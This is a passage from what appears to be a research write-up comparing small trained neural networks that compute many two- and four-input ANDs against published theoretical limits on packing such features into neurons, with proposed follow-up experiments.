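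A task with a long list of two-input ANDs can still be easy. 32 inputs form only 496 pairs, and an OR of all 496 ANDs is true whenever at least two inputs are true, which a single neuron can detect. To show that the network computes many different ANDs, an experiment would need lists with far fewer than 496 pairs, and false examples with many pairs of true inputs that aren't on the list.

### Comparison with the theoretical limits

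Part of the gap between the trained networks and the theory comes from training. A network with at least as many neurons as ANDs can compute the OR exactly by using one neuron per AND. When such a network makes errors, as Kong and colleagues' eight-neuron network does, training has failed to find those weights. Single-output networks also seem to use more opposing neurons than they need. If they could work with as few as the three-output network used, the packing estimate would nearly double.

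The weights could also store much longer lists. There are 35,960 possible ANDs of four out of 32 inputs, so specifying a list of 64 takes about 670 bits, a little over one bit for each of the 545 weights and biases in the network with 16 neurons. But errors in that network began at 16 ANDs, which take only about 200 bits to specify. In all three sizes of network, errors began at roughly a third of a bit per parameter. Adler and Shavit's lower bound only excludes lists that the parameters can't store, so it doesn't explain why these networks failed, nor does it guarantee that weights for the longer lists exist.

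Small size accounts for another part of the gap. Adler and Shavit's bound limits d neurons to on the order of d²/log d features, or about 205 ANDs for 32 neurons if the constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2. Their construction needs on the order of √k·log k neurons for k ANDs, which is 48 neurons for 64 ANDs before any constant factor. So even a nearly optimal design would hardly do better than dedicated neurons at this scale.

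The theorem that Hänni and colleagues prove for larger ANDs doesn't apply to networks this small either. For ANDs of four inputs, its construction connects each input to each neuron with probability log²m/d^(1/4). With m = 32, this exceeds 1 until d, the number of neurons, reaches about 21,000. The results for networks with 16 to 64 neurons are therefore not evidence for or against the theorem.

The largest differences come from the task and the score. The table shows how much wider the layer has to be when the number of true inputs, s, doubles from 3 to 6, considering only how each result depends on s.

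| Result | What has to be accurate | Growth with s | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, random inputs | All ANDs after a cut-off, for nearly all inputs | s | 2 |
| Li and colleagues, every input | All ANDs after a cut-off, for every input | s² | 4 |
| Newgas | Values, on average | s² | 4 |
| Hänni and colleagues | Values, for every pair and input | s⁴ | 16 |
| Adler and Shavit | Exact answers, for any list of ANDs | s·2^s | 16 |

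These are rough extrapolations. Hänni and colleagues hold s fixed, and their row uses the larger of their two error terms. Li and colleagues assume large s, and their width is the size of the stored vector. Still, the penalty for the same change in sparsity can be a factor of 2 or a factor of 16, even without accounting for training.

In Li and colleagues' simulations, accuracy on the same task depended heavily on the cut-off. In one setting, 1,024 inputs were true out of about a trillion. A cut-off halfway between the values for one and two true inputs got every AND right in only 2 of 4,096 random trials. A slightly higher cut-off, with vectors of the same size, succeeded in 3,984. The higher cut-off helps because false inputs far outnumber true ones, which makes large errors more likely among pairs with one true input.

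In another setting, with a vast number of inputs, all 4,096 trials were error-free, yet the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. This is because the expectation includes extremely rare cases in which an enormous number of ANDs fail at once. A theorem about expected errors and an experiment that counts successful runs can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same circuit.

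Shi and colleagues decline to rank the published bounds because the tasks and resources differ. The two sets of trained networks are hard to compare for the same reason. Newgas's networks approximate about five ANDs per neuron, with a separate output for each AND and a readout of ten million weights. Adler and colleagues' networks detect about one AND per neuron, but each AND has four inputs instead of two, half of the examples include near misses, and the network has a single output. The lower number therefore isn't evidence that gradient descent is worse at sharing neurons in the OR task.

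Neither group reports the sweeps needed to separate these causes. Newgas didn't run a full grid of d and s, and it is still unknown whether the measured loss follows s²/d. Changing m while keeping d and s fixed would test whether accuracy is independent of the number of ANDs. For the OR task, varying the number of inputs would be most useful, since the packing estimate predicts that this will move the limit away from one AND per neuron.

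Two more sweeps would show how much of the limit is due to training. The first would start a network with as many ANDs as neurons from the dedicated solution, then add ANDs to the list and keep training. The second would train networks for longer, since those in the list-length experiments made at most 100 passes through their data, compared with 1,000 for the networks with several outputs.
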